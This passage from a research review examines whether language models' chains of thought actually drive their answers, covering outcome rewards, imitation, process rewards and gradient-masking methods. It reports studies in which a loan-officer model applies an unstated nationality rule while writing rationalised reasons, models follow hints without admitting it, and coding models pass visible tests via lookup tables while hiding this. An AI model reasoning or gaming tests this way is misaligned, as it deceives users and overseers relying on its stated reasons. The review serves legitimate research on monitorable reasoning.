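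The second score, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), measures whether someone else could get the answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears in the chain and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the model's two answers match and 0 otherwise. The chain "12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, add them" gives 408 with or without the question, so it scores 1. The chain "multiply by the units and the tens separately, then add" would score 0 because it omits the numbers needed to get the answer without the question.

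A model that has memorised a product and then writes out a perfect derivation has high SR and low CIR. The scores would be reversed for private shorthand that the model relies on to reach its answer. A chain can also have an SR of 1 without containing every necessary step.

### What imitating answers does to the reasoning

Some of the early evidence on imitation comes from Lobo and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions about medicine and everyday situations, paired with answers but no reasoning. They planned to do the same with the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but found it hard to improve accuracy that way, so they included the worked steps as well.

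After fine-tuning on medical or common-sense answers, the Llama model generally kept its final answer more often when the researchers cut its reasoning short or replaced part of it with dots. Its answers now depended less on the reasoning it wrote. The two GPT models changed little.

The Llama model's reasoning had also become much worse. On a medical question about a man with a painful eye and blurred vision, the fine-tuned model repeated in step after step that he had pain or blurry vision and that this was serious. Removing such repetition can hardly change an answer, so part of the measured loss of faithfulness may be a loss of content. The original model's answers didn't always follow from its reasoning either. On the same question, it concluded that the man had herpes simplex, then chose the option for herpes zoster.

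Lobo and colleagues found that the Llama model's reasoning was more faithful after training on GSM8K, which includes worked steps, than after training on only the answers to medical or common-sense questions. But the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the steps may not be the cause.

More recently, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four small models that already wrote a separate chain of thought before answering. They used chemistry questions with responses that gave an explanation and then the answer, but the place for the chain of thought was empty or missing. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B no longer wrote any complete, non-empty chains of thought on chemistry questions, even though their accuracy on those questions had risen to between 50 and 57 percent.

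The habit spread to other subjects. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid chain of thought for only 60 percent of the problems after training in its usual format. It could still reason well when it did so, getting 98 percent of those problems right. It solved only about half of the rest, which brought its overall accuracy down to 80 percent.

The results depended heavily on small details of formatting. A Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 lost all its valid chains on chemistry questions when the training examples left out the markers around the reasoning, but kept 71 percent of them when the examples contained an empty pair of markers. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, did better on GSM8K without the markers. Because fine-tuning on an empty chain of thought teaches a model to write empty chains, Twist and colleagues excluded the empty chain from the loss. This preserved many more valid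 chains in three of the models, though far from all of them on chemistry questions.

Adding reasoning to the training data did not reliably fix the problem. Training on chains written by GPT-5-mini worked well for Qwen3-8B and the Llama model, but Olmo-3-7B produced valid chains on only 22 percent of GSM8K problems, mostly because it left the chains unfinished.

This study examines whether a model writes a chain of thought at all, a more basic question than whether the chain is faithful. The training responses also contained explanations, so they were closer to polished solutions than to answer-only data. A model could have moved some of its reasoning into the explanation.

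*MENLO* (2025) reports a similar failure in models that judge how natural a text sounds to native speakers of 47 languages. Models fine-tuned without reasoning tended to copy a placeholder from the prompt, "Your analysis and reasoning here", instead of writing any analysis, so reinforcement learning then had little reasoning to build on. For Qwen3-4B, which already reasoned, this fine-tuning lowered the main score by 2.0 points, whereas reinforcement learning from the original model raised it by 4.0. Llama 4 Scout, which did not already reason, gained 8.1 points from fine-tuning.

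Imitating steps doesn't guarantee faithful reasoning at every stage of training, either. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) tracked how often transformers trained on written steps gave a right answer after a wrong chain. This was rare at first, when the models got both wrong. It became common midway through training, then declined as the chains became as accurate as the answers. A developer who stopped training too soon could end up with a model that had found a shortcut to the answers but had not yet learned the steps.

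### Forty tasks with an outcome reward

An outcome reward never penalises a model for reasoning, so good reasoning might develop because it leads to right answers. Yu and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had learned to follow instructions but not to write long chains of thought. They chose 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can mark, including ciphers, sudokus, geometry and rearranging grids of numbers. For each task, they trained a copy of the model on 20,000 examples and let it write up to 1,024 tokens before answering.

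CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, meaning that cutting the reasoning short barely changed the model's answer. Tasks with higher CIR before training tended to have higher CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40), and the same was true of SR (0.62).

The outcome reward did not always detach the reasoning from the answer, since CIR held steady or rose on 21 tasks. But it did not reliably connect them either, because both scores rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks with smaller gains, SR fell 63 percent of the time.

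In a geometry task, training led the model to write out slopes and equations of lines and then calculate where they crossed. By contrast, when the model had to flip, rotate and crop a grid of numbers, training improved its accuracy, but its reasoning shrank to a vague plan that never gave the grid's contents after each operation. A Llama model trained on a number puzzle called futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions. The models in *MENLO* did much the same after imitation training, so more than one kind of training can lead a model to copy a placeholder.

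Yu and colleagues suspected that many of the tasks didn't need written reasoning, so they trained a second set of models with the same reward but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that could reason finished an average of about 5 percentage points behind the ones that couldn't. On the other tasks, they finished 18 points ahead. Where the written reasoning had become vague and unimportant, the model would have learned the task about as well without it.

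This result also narrows the criticism of outcome rewards, because the model didn't abandon reasoning it depended on. It learned to get the answer directly, and the reward did nothing to keep the written reasoning connected to the answer.

### A few expert traces first

Perhaps the model never produced useful reasoning on the harder tasks, so the reward had nothing to strengthen. To test this, Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini solve examples step by step, as if teaching a student, and fine-tuned the model on a few of these solutions before reinforcement learning. They left the final answers out of this training, so the model still had to learn them from the reward.

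| Expert traces before reinforcement learning | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30 percent without expert traces and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets of them. Even two examples helped. Two examples can't teach much about eight kinds of puzzle, so they probably showed the model a way of working that it could already manage but rarely tried.

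Imitation made the later reasoning more faithful in this experiment, where Yu and colleagues had models imitate explicit steps. Lobo and colleagues, whose models imitated bare answers, found the opposite. Part of the rise in SR may reflect o3-mini's instructions to write so that a verifier could follow. The rise in CIR is harder to explain by style, because CIR depends on what the model does with its own text.

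### Rewarding the connection itself

Yu and colleagues also tried to do without expert traces by adding the model's SR or CIR to its reward:

reward = outcome reward + α × SR, or reward = outcome reward + β × CIR.

Training on either score generally raised the other, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The model could have raised SR just by restating the question in its reasoning, so the researchers also calculated a stricter version that removed any paraphrase of the question, and that score rose too. The extra reward didn't improve accuracy on tasks the model could already hardly do, since it contains no new information about how to solve them.

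However, CIR can go wrong as a reward. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that cutting a chain short removes information as well as reasoning. They inserted one sentence that gave away the answer and varied its position in otherwise unchanged chains. Depending on that position, a simple truncation score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68, and a score based on inserted mistakes ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

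After training with CIR as an extra reward, Gemma-3-4B wrote chains averaging 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward alone. Only 30 percent of the shorter chains explicitly derived the final answer. A reward based on inserted mistakes lowered the share of chains in which the model corrected itself from 18 to 12 percent, presumably because a model that repairs an inserted mistake loses the reward.

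Yu, Chen and colleagues instead shuffle the lines of the chain and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. The order should matter when each line builds on earlier ones. The method, CRoS, keeps the content of each line but has its own limitation. The partial products 48 and 360 are equally useful in either order, so shuffling them shouldn't affect a model that relies on both.

They compared these rewards on new kinds of puzzle and on planted hints. The third column gives the share of hint-influenced answers whose reasoning included a statement that the hint was used, and the last gives the rate of sycophancy, or giving in to a hint.

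| Training of Gemma-3-4B | Correct on new tasks | Admits the hint | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| Outcome reward | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| Outcome reward and CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| Outcome reward and CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

Outcome reward alone made little difference to how often the model admitted using a hint. The rate fell for three types of hint but rose from 11.1 to 16.0 percent for answers hidden in metadata. Adding CIR nearly halved the average rate, even though CIR is meant to measure one aspect of faithfulness. The CIR model did almost as well as the outcome-reward model on the tasks it had trained on, which fits what Yu and colleagues found, but much worse on new ones.

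CRoS gave the best accuracy and the most disclosure of hints, but its model also followed hints about twice as often as the untrained one. If the last two columns apply to the same questions, it followed a hint without disclosing it on about 14 percent of them, compared with about 8 percent before training. A user might therefore see more answers influenced by undisclosed hints, even though the written reasoning disclosed hints more often on average.

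### A rule that the model never states

The loan experiment in *Do models say what they learn?* distinguishes whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer from whether it states the real reason for that answer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to act as a loan officer and rewarded it for matching their labels, which were "approve" for every Canadian applicant and "reject" for every American, whatever their income, age or job.

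After about 150 training steps, the model had learned the rule and followed it in about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new cases. But it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9 percent of its responses, barely up from 42.8 percent before training, and usually only when summarising the application.

The model's written reasons changed to suit its decision. The researchers gave it two applications from 65-year-old men whose yearly expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, identical except for nationality. The model described the Canadian's shortfall as a minor concern that his steady job outweighed. It described the American's as a sign of financial strain and wrote that his age suggested he might soon retire.

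The model mostly followed its written reasoning, rather than deciding first and writing reasoning that had no effect. The researchers took 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the question and kept the reasoning as it was. About 85 percent of the decisions stayed the same. However, nationality had already determined whether the reasoning would be favourable.

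This reasoning is largely faithful by one standard, because most of the information about nationality passed through it on the way to the decision, but it fails the standard of Barez and colleagues because it doesn't identify the factor that mattered. It could score well on a truncation test and still give readers a false reason for the bank's refusal of the loan.

The reward can only strengthen reasoning that the model sometimes writes, and there may have been little to strengthen here, because a chat model has probably learned not to judge people openly by nationality. When the researchers tried other rules, the model came to cite a factor more often if citing it had correlated with right answers before training, and less often if it had correlated with wrong ones. These changes were small. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they tested only one model, on very simple rules that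 can be applied without intermediate steps.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) also found that, in models that handle both images and text, the written reasoning often became less faithful during training with an outcome reward. Rewarding correct answers only when the reasoning supported them helped keep the two consistent.

### How early does the answer settle?

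If a model often reaches its answer before it finishes reasoning, the text that follows could be explanation after the fact. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped models after every sentence of their reasoning and made them answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 percent of cases, and it wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

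Tasks varied widely around this average. The answer changed at least once on about 81 percent of mathematics problems and 41 percent of multiple-choice questions, but on only 2 percent of tasks where the model had to pick a software tool. In many cases, the model switched to another answer for a sentence or two and then went back. When the researchers ignored these brief changes, the figure for mathematics was still about 76 percent.

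Text after the last change can still serve a purpose. If a model works out 408 and then checks it against an estimate, the check doesn't change the answer because 408 is right, but it would have mattered if the answer had been 84. In practice, though, most of this text seems unnecessary. When Datta and colleagues trained a simple detector to predict when the answer had settled and stopped Qwen3-4B there, they saved about 500 tokens per question and lost about 2 percent in accuracy.

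The study tested finished models that had been through several kinds of training. These models often settled on an answer early, but the study didn't compare imitation with reward, so we can't tell which is responsible.

### When an outcome reward teaches checking

The strongest reply to the worry about outcome rewards comes from a task where the model judges solutions instead of writing them. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem and someone else's solution. The model wrote its thoughts, marked each step as right or wrong, and then gave a verdict on the final answer. Its reward depended only on the verdict.

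In one example, a solution claims that 0 raised to an enormous power is 1, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. A model that examines this step will notice that the solution swapped the base and the exponent, and will reject the answer. Careful checking leads to more correct verdicts, so rewarding correct verdicts can also strengthen the checking.

In mathematics, training on labels for whole solutions made models better at finding errors in individual steps. Fan and colleagues trained models on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall, then tested them on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step or recognise that there is none. The F1 score, which balances success on faulty solutions against success on sound ones, rose from 63.8 to 77.7 for one version of Qwen3-4B and from 60.3 to 85.2 for a version that already wrote long chains of thought.

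They also derived a lower bound on how much the model's thoughts must reveal about which steps are right:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C.

A is the uncertainty about the correct verdict after the model has read the solution but before it has written anything. B is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's final error rate. C is the uncertainty about the verdict that would remain for someone who knew which steps were right.

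Suppose half of the solutions are right and the model can't tell which at first sight, so A is 1 bit. If it ends up wrong 10 percent of the time, B is 0.47. If the steps determine the verdict, C is 0, and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But if the model could already judge solutions with 90 percent confidence at first sight, A would also be 0.47 and the bound would be zero.

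The bound is weaker than it may look. If a faulty step always makes the solution wrong, a thought of just "this is wrong" contains information about the steps, though it doesn't locate the fault. The ProcessBench scores are better evidence because the model has to find the first mistake.

Under the formula, the effect should appear only when the verdict is hard to guess without checking, training makes the verdicts more accurate, and the outcome depends largely on whether the steps are correct. Fan and colleagues add that the model must already be able to write sensible step-by-step checks.

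The experiments include cases where a condition seems to fail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at giving verdicts, but its ability to find wrong steps peaked early and then declined, perhaps because it had found a shortcut. A version of the same model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1 improved at both. Gains were smaller for software agents, averaging between 2.5 and 5.4 points, because an agent can fail by never taking a necessary action even when each action it takes is reasonable.

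The same reward raised the model's step-finding score by 13.9 points when it could write out its thoughts first, but by only 0.7 points when it gave labels alone. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on the writing. This still doesn't establish that a model trained to solve problems will report its own reasoning faithfully, because the steps this model learned to check came from someone else, and the researchers scored its judgments for accuracy without comparing them to the computation behind them.

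### Why hard tasks make the reasoning necessary

On an easy task, a model can earn an outcome reward by computing the answer internally, whatever it writes, or by working the answer out in writing. Both earn the same reward, so nothing pushes the model towards working in writing. On a task too long to do internally, the model needs the written steps to get the answer, so they have to affect it. The parity problem is the clearest case, since the transformer learned it only with written intermediate results.

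Yu and colleagues saw this when they trained on the hardest problems in MATH with only the outcome reward. Accuracy rose from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The reasoning also became longer and more detailed. The same kind of reward had left many of the puzzle models with empty plans, but here it produced reasoning that the model used and another model could follow.

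Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. In Lobo and colleagues' tests, cutting GPT-4's reasoning short barely changed its answers, even before any fine-tuning, probably because it could answer many of the questions without written reasoning. Several current models can multiply four-digit numbers without writing out the steps, so when they do write steps, those may no longer be what produces the answer. As models improve, they can stop needing written reasoning for a task that once required it, so a faithfulness score measured on an older model won't carry over to its successor.

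## Do process data and process rewards make reasoning more faithful?

A written step can be correct without helping to produce the answer. Suppose a model has memorised that 12 × 34 is 408, and writes "12 × 4 = 48, 12 × 30 = 360, 48 + 360 = 408" before answering. Every line is correct, but the model would have answered 408 without them. Most feedback on steps misses this, because a person or program checking a line can see whether it is correct but not whether the model used it.

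*LIFT* (2025), a method for training models to rely more on what they write, therefore tests a step by swapping it for a different statement and measuring how much less likely the original answer becomes:

faithfulness of a step = log p(answer | question, original steps) − log p(answer | question, steps with one replaced).

If the swap lowers the probability of 408 from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores log 3, or about 1.1. If the probability doesn't change, the step scores 0, even if it is correct.

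Even this kind of test may overstate faithfulness. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models lists of facts about made-up words, such as "the blick of Dax is Wug" and "the florp of Wug is Zim", and asked for the florp of the blick of Dax. The model had to write the intermediate step, "Wug", before the answer, "Zim". When the researchers replaced the written step with a different word, Qwen3-4B switched to the answer implied by the new word 88.2 percent of the time.

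They then left the text unchanged and used activation patching at that step, replacing the model's internal state with one from a run in which the step came out differently. The answer switched only 76.9 percent of the time. The gap between the two tests was largest on the easiest questions, at 20 points, possibly because a model can react to an edited word even if it had not relied on the original. The patching test also misses some real dependence, since using it to change the underlying fact in the question switched only 83 percent of answers.

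All of these runs ended in the right answer. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, used its steps less, and its score on the patching test fell from 68 percent on two-step questions to 30 percent on six-step ones.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, was the first large comparison of the two kinds of feedback. The researchers trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, as in STaR. Another imitated the human-written solutions that come with the problems. Each version made 96 attempts at each test problem, and the researchers either took the most common answer or had a second model, the checker, choose one.

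People then read solutions with right answers and marked any wrong steps.

| Training | How the answer was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | Most common | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Most common | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward | Checker trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Checker trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
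| Human solutions | Checker trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training produced almost the same share of wrong answers, but outcome reward led to many more wrong steps in solutions with right answers. The exact size of that gap is uncertain because the human markers often disagreed. The 19.8 percent figure would be 7.9 percent if it counted only mistakes that both markers saw, and 31.7 percent if it counted mistakes that either marker saw.

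Surprisingly, the checker trained only on answers agreed with human labels for the steps more often (85 percent of the time) than with the labels it had trained on (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for the checker than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to correct answers.

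An example from Uesato and colleagues shows why a count of wrong steps doesn't measure faithfulness. The model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly wrote 3 × 2 = 6 and 6 × 2 = 12, but explained the second line by saying that there are "2 days in a day". The markers rightly counted this as an error, but the two multiplications could still be exactly how the model got 12. Uesato and colleagues also caution that written steps need not represent a model's internal reasoning.

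OpenAI then repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more human feedback. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions and used them to train a checker. The checker estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. One doubtful step is therefore enough to give the whole solution a low score. For example, a solution whose three steps get 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 scores 0.34.

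A version of GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, and the checker trained on steps picked the one it scored highest. Its pick had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the same checker picked a right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a checker trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most common answer.

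The two checkers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. Labels for steps still worked best, which is good evidence that feedback on steps makes a better checker. The result doesn't show whether the model that wrote the solutions used its steps to reach its answers, because that model never trained on the checker's scores.

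### Discarding right answers with bad steps

Later researchers brought such checkers into reinforcement learning, where an outcome reward gives every step in a solution the same credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B and found that 18.2 percent of the steps were wrong in solutions that reached the right answer, while 49.9 percent were right in solutions that reached a wrong one. An outcome reward reinforces those wrong steps and discourages those right ones.

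Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, deal with this by choosing which attempts the model trains on. In one of their examples, a model has to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. It first weighs the two lightest against the two heaviest, which would not balance even if all the coins were genuine. All its later deductions depend on this weighing, yet its answer, two, is correct.

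The PROF method has the model make more attempts than training will use. A checker scores every step, and each attempt gets the average of its step scores. Among the attempts with right answers, PROF keeps those with the highest averages. Among the wrong ones, it keeps those with the lowest averages or picks at random, depending on the version. It also balances the two groups, so if six of eight attempts are right and there is room for four, it keeps two right and two wrong. Training then uses the ordinary outcome reward, so the checker's scores only affect which attempts are kept.

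Claude judged that 26 percent of the right answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave before this training came with flawed reasoning. Discarding the half of the solutions with the lowest average scores from the checker removed 66 percent of the flawed ones. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50 percent, so the checker helps but is far from precise.

| Average accuracy on five mathematics tests | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
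|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| Outcome reward plus step scores | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PROF, wrong attempts picked at random | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |
| PROF, wrong attempts picked by score | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |

Filtering usually raised accuracy, although one version lowered the Llama model's by about a point. It also requires extra computation to generate attempts that the model then discards. With the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain remained when the researchers gave ordinary training the same amount of computation.

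The effect on reasoning was smaller. Claude found flaws in 6 percent of right-answer solutions from the model trained with PROF and 8 percent of those from the model trained with outcome reward alone. Claude was judging whether the steps were sound, although Ye and colleagues describe this as a measure of faithfulness. They also restarted solutions from intermediate steps and found that steps written by the PROF model more often led to the right answer. This shows that the steps are useful to build on, which is closer to showing that they cause the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would have reached the same answer without them.

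### Making the answer depend on the written reasoning

The few expert traces that improved CIR and SR in the puzzle experiments changed what the model imitated before reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues instead changed how the model learns from its attempts. Their aim is for everything in the question that affects the answer to pass through the chain of thought. They keep the model's attempts and rewards as they are and intervene only when training adjusts the model's weights, in one of four ways:

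- The *update mask* stops the answer from drawing directly on the question while training calculates the adjustment.
- The *gradient mask* lets the answer draw on the question but prevents training from strengthening that link.
- *CoT Gradient* lets only the tokens in the chain of thought change the weights directly.
- *FACT* disturbs the model's internal representation of the question, so that a direct route from question to answer becomes less dependable.

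To measure the result, they calculate how sensitive the answer is to a small change in each token. If gₜ is the sensitivity to token t, the share that belongs to the chain of thought is

share of the chain = (sum of gₜ over the chain) / (sum of gₜ over all tokens).

If the sensitivities add up to 2 for the question, 6 for the chain and 2 for the answer itself, the chain's share is 0.6 and the question's is 0.2. A faithful model should have a high share for the chain and a low one for the question. As with SR, another model should be able to predict the answer from the chain alone. These measures correctly ranked two models by how often their output acknowledged following a hint, which was 89.4 percent for Qwen3-8B and 54.3 percent for a DeepSeek model. A measure based on hiding the whole chain ranked them in the reverse order.

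The first training task was arithmetic with a hint, a professor's guess that was right 75 percent of the time. Under ordinary training, a small Gemma model learned to follow the guess but rarely mentioned it. All four interventions made the guess appear in the chain much more often. That alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a chain that works out the answer properly also contains the guess whenever the guess is right. The researchers therefore tested which copy of the guess the answer depended on by changing it in either the question or the chain. With ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the copy in the question. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, it depended about equally on both copies or more on the one in the chain. CoT Gradient also made the model much more accurate when the guess was wrong.

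In the second task, the model had to repair faulty programs and could see the tests its program had to pass. It could cheat by writing a table of the right output for each visible test. With every method, the programs soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 percent of the hidden ones. The ordinary model and the one with the gradient mask almost never revealed in their reasoning that they were building such a table. With the other three methods, the model revealed it far more often, so someone reading the reasoning could catch the cheating, although the methods did not stop it.

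The last test checked whether the habit carries over when training includes no hints. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and added wrong hints only afterwards. The model trained with CoT Gradient matched the ordinarily trained model in accuracy and followed the wrong hints about as often. When it followed one, the hint's value appeared in its chain of thought about 90 percent of the time, while the ordinarily trained model mentioned hints less and less as training went on.

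CoT Gradient therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy on that task. The two masks needed too much memory to run on it, since their memory use grows with the square of the text's length.

### Supervising reasoning that the model never writes

Some models reason partly in latent steps, which are lists of numbers that the model passes to itself instead of words. Nobody can read these steps, so a developer can't mark them right or wrong. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training latent steps in GPT-2 on school mathematics problems.

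Their basic method resembles the gradual removal of steps used to teach networks to multiply. At each stage of training, a latent step replaces one more written step, and the model has to predict the written steps that remain. In one variant, each latent step must also lie close to the average of the word representations in the written step it replaces. In another, a separate decoder has to reconstruct the written step from the latent one.

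| Supervision | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no latent steps | 18.7% |
| Answers only, with latent steps | 18.3% |
| Remaining written steps | 31.2% |
| Remaining written steps, latent steps close to the word average | 23.2% |
| Remaining written steps, latent steps that a decoder can turn back into text | 39.1% |
| All steps written out | 43.1% |

When the model trained only on answers, the latent steps were useless. The training signal reached mainly the first step and weakened along the chain, so the later steps were barely trained. Supervising the remaining written steps, without the decoder, raised accuracy by more than half. Adding the decoder to that supervision brought accuracy to more than double the answers-only score, four points below that of a model that writes out every step. Adding the decoder to answers-only training did not help, and accuracy stayed at 18.2 percent.

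Chen and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted a probe to recover the written steps from the latent ones. The probe recovered more from the more accurate models. But as in the multiplication experiments, the probe alone can't show that a model uses this information, and the best version was trained specifically to make its latent steps recoverable. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to replace one latent step and measure the effect on later steps and the answer.

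### How wrong steps teach a model to skip them

All these remedies assume that good process data exists. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, asked what happens when some of the steps in it are wrong. They trained three-layer transformers from scratch on two million short calculations such as

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

The arithmetic is modular, so numbers wrap around after 96 and −1 becomes 96. The first expression is the question, the second is the reasoning step, and the last number is the answer.

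They then added two kinds of noise. In some examples, they replaced a number in the question with a random one, and in others they replaced the result in the step. They never changed the answer. An example with a changed step might read 2 × 9 − 19 → 50 − 19 → 96, where 96 is the right answer to the question but the step gives 31.

A trained network can therefore get its answer by continuing from the step it has written, which the researchers call stepwise reasoning, or by calculating from the question and ignoring the step, which they call skip-step reasoning. Both give the same answers on clean data, so the researchers used two tests. The first checks whether the network's written step and answer are both correct. The second replaces the number in the step with a random one. When the altered step reads 50 − 19, a stepwise network answers 31, while a skip-step network still gives the original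 answer, 96.

When the steps contained little noise, the networks passed both tests almost perfectly. Adding noise to the steps changed little until it reached a threshold, beyond which the networks relied less and less on their steps. The threshold was higher when the questions were also noisier.

Errors in the steps make them a less reliable guide to the answer. Suppose a random number corrupts 1 percent of questions and 10 percent of steps. A network that continues from the step gets about 90 percent of answers right, while one that calculates from the question gets about 99 percent. Training rewards better predictions, so it eventually favours skipping the step.

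That doesn't explain why the networks were faithful on clean data, where both methods predict equally well, or why they tolerated a little more noise in the steps than in the questions. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find the simpler of two rules that work about equally well. Continuing from the step takes one subtraction, while starting from the question takes a multiplication and a subtraction. To test this explanation, they made skipping harder by using longer questions of the form (a + b) × c − d, and the networks tolerated more noise before they began to skip. In another test on clean data, they put the simple expression before the complicated one, and the networks still relied on the simple one, which ruled out its position next to the answer as the reason.

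When trained with 1 percent noise in the questions and 10 percent in the steps, one network first learned the format and then stepwise reasoning, with about 90 percent accuracy. It then used the question and the step together. When they disagreed, it spread its prediction almost evenly over all 97 numbers, as if it had detected the conflict. Finally it switched to skipping the steps, and accuracy rose to about 99 percent. Longer training therefore made this network more accurate but less faithful. A five-layer network also switched to skipping, and did so sooner.

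How far a network progressed through the stages depended on the balance of noise between the questions and the steps. With 10 percent noise in both, it stayed in the middle stage throughout training. With 10 percent in the questions and 1 percent in the steps, it settled on stepwise reasoning. The timing, and sometimes the final method, also varied with the random starting conditions.

The paper also reports more skipping on problems with a built-in shortcut, such as multiplication by zero at the end. This result is harder to interpret because, if the last operation is × 0, the answer is 0 whatever number the step contains. Even a network that always used the step would appear to ignore it.

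These findings suggest that filtering process data only by final answer is risky, because it leaves in the harmful pattern of wrong steps followed by right answers. PROF's filtering may therefore have a second benefit, since removing flawed solutions might keep the noise below the threshold. Nobody has measured that threshold for a large language model, and mistakes in real solutions are not random numbers. The experiment also tested only imitation, so it doesn't show how the same noise would affect reinforcement learning.

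### Rewarding the appearance of reasoning

A model rewarded for good-looking steps may learn only to write good-looking steps. Ye and colleagues saw this happen when they added step scores directly to the reward. The model wrote longer, more repetitive solutions, which raised its average step score, but its accuracy fell below that of ordinary training in all three models they tested. *VeriGate* (2026) warns more generally that a model trained on a learned checker's scores can exploit the checker's systematic mistakes.

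Process rewards can encourage useless steps even when the checker is accurate. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) rewarded small models for each sentence that the source material supported. The models began writing true sentences that added nothing to the reasoning. The researchers then penalised sentences too similar to an earlier one. This discourages repetition, but a true sentence that is new and irrelevant would still be rewarded.

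One reply is to replace the learned checker with a program, so that there is no learned judgment to exploit. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each step has declared input and output types, and a program checks that the step matches them. A step can still pass without affecting the answer, so this method protects the correctness check but doesn't show whether the model relies on the steps to reach its answer.

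PROF and the information-flow methods instead keep the step score out of the reward. This gives the model less incentive to write steps that a checker will score highly, although PROF still selects for such steps.

The remaining option is to reward causal use, and the most promising attempt so far is CRoS, the reward based on shuffling the lines of a reasoning chain. Yu and colleagues also had another model judge the reasoning. Averaged over budgets from 1 to 128 attempts, their model solved 43.4 percent of new puzzles with both a right answer and sound reasoning, compared with 41.4 percent for the closest competing method. But they measure the effect of shuffling on a frozen copy of the model from before training, so a high score means that the original model would have depended on the order of the lines. The model in training could write such chains and still get its answers some other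 way.

### The interventions compared

Only some of these studies tested whether the answer depends on the steps. The others measured whether the steps were correct or whether a probe could recover them.

| Intervention | What it supervises | What the researchers measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions (Uesato and colleagues) | Written steps | Correctness of answers and steps | Similar answer accuracy to outcome reward; wrong steps behind 11.4% of right answers instead of 19.8% |
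| Checker trained on step labels (Lightman and colleagues) | The checker, not the model that writes | Correctness of the chosen answers | 78.2% on MATH problems; better than a checker trained on answers |
| PROF (Ye and colleagues) | Which attempts the model trains on | Correctness of answers and steps | Usually higher accuracy; flawed reasoning in 6% of right answers instead of 8% |
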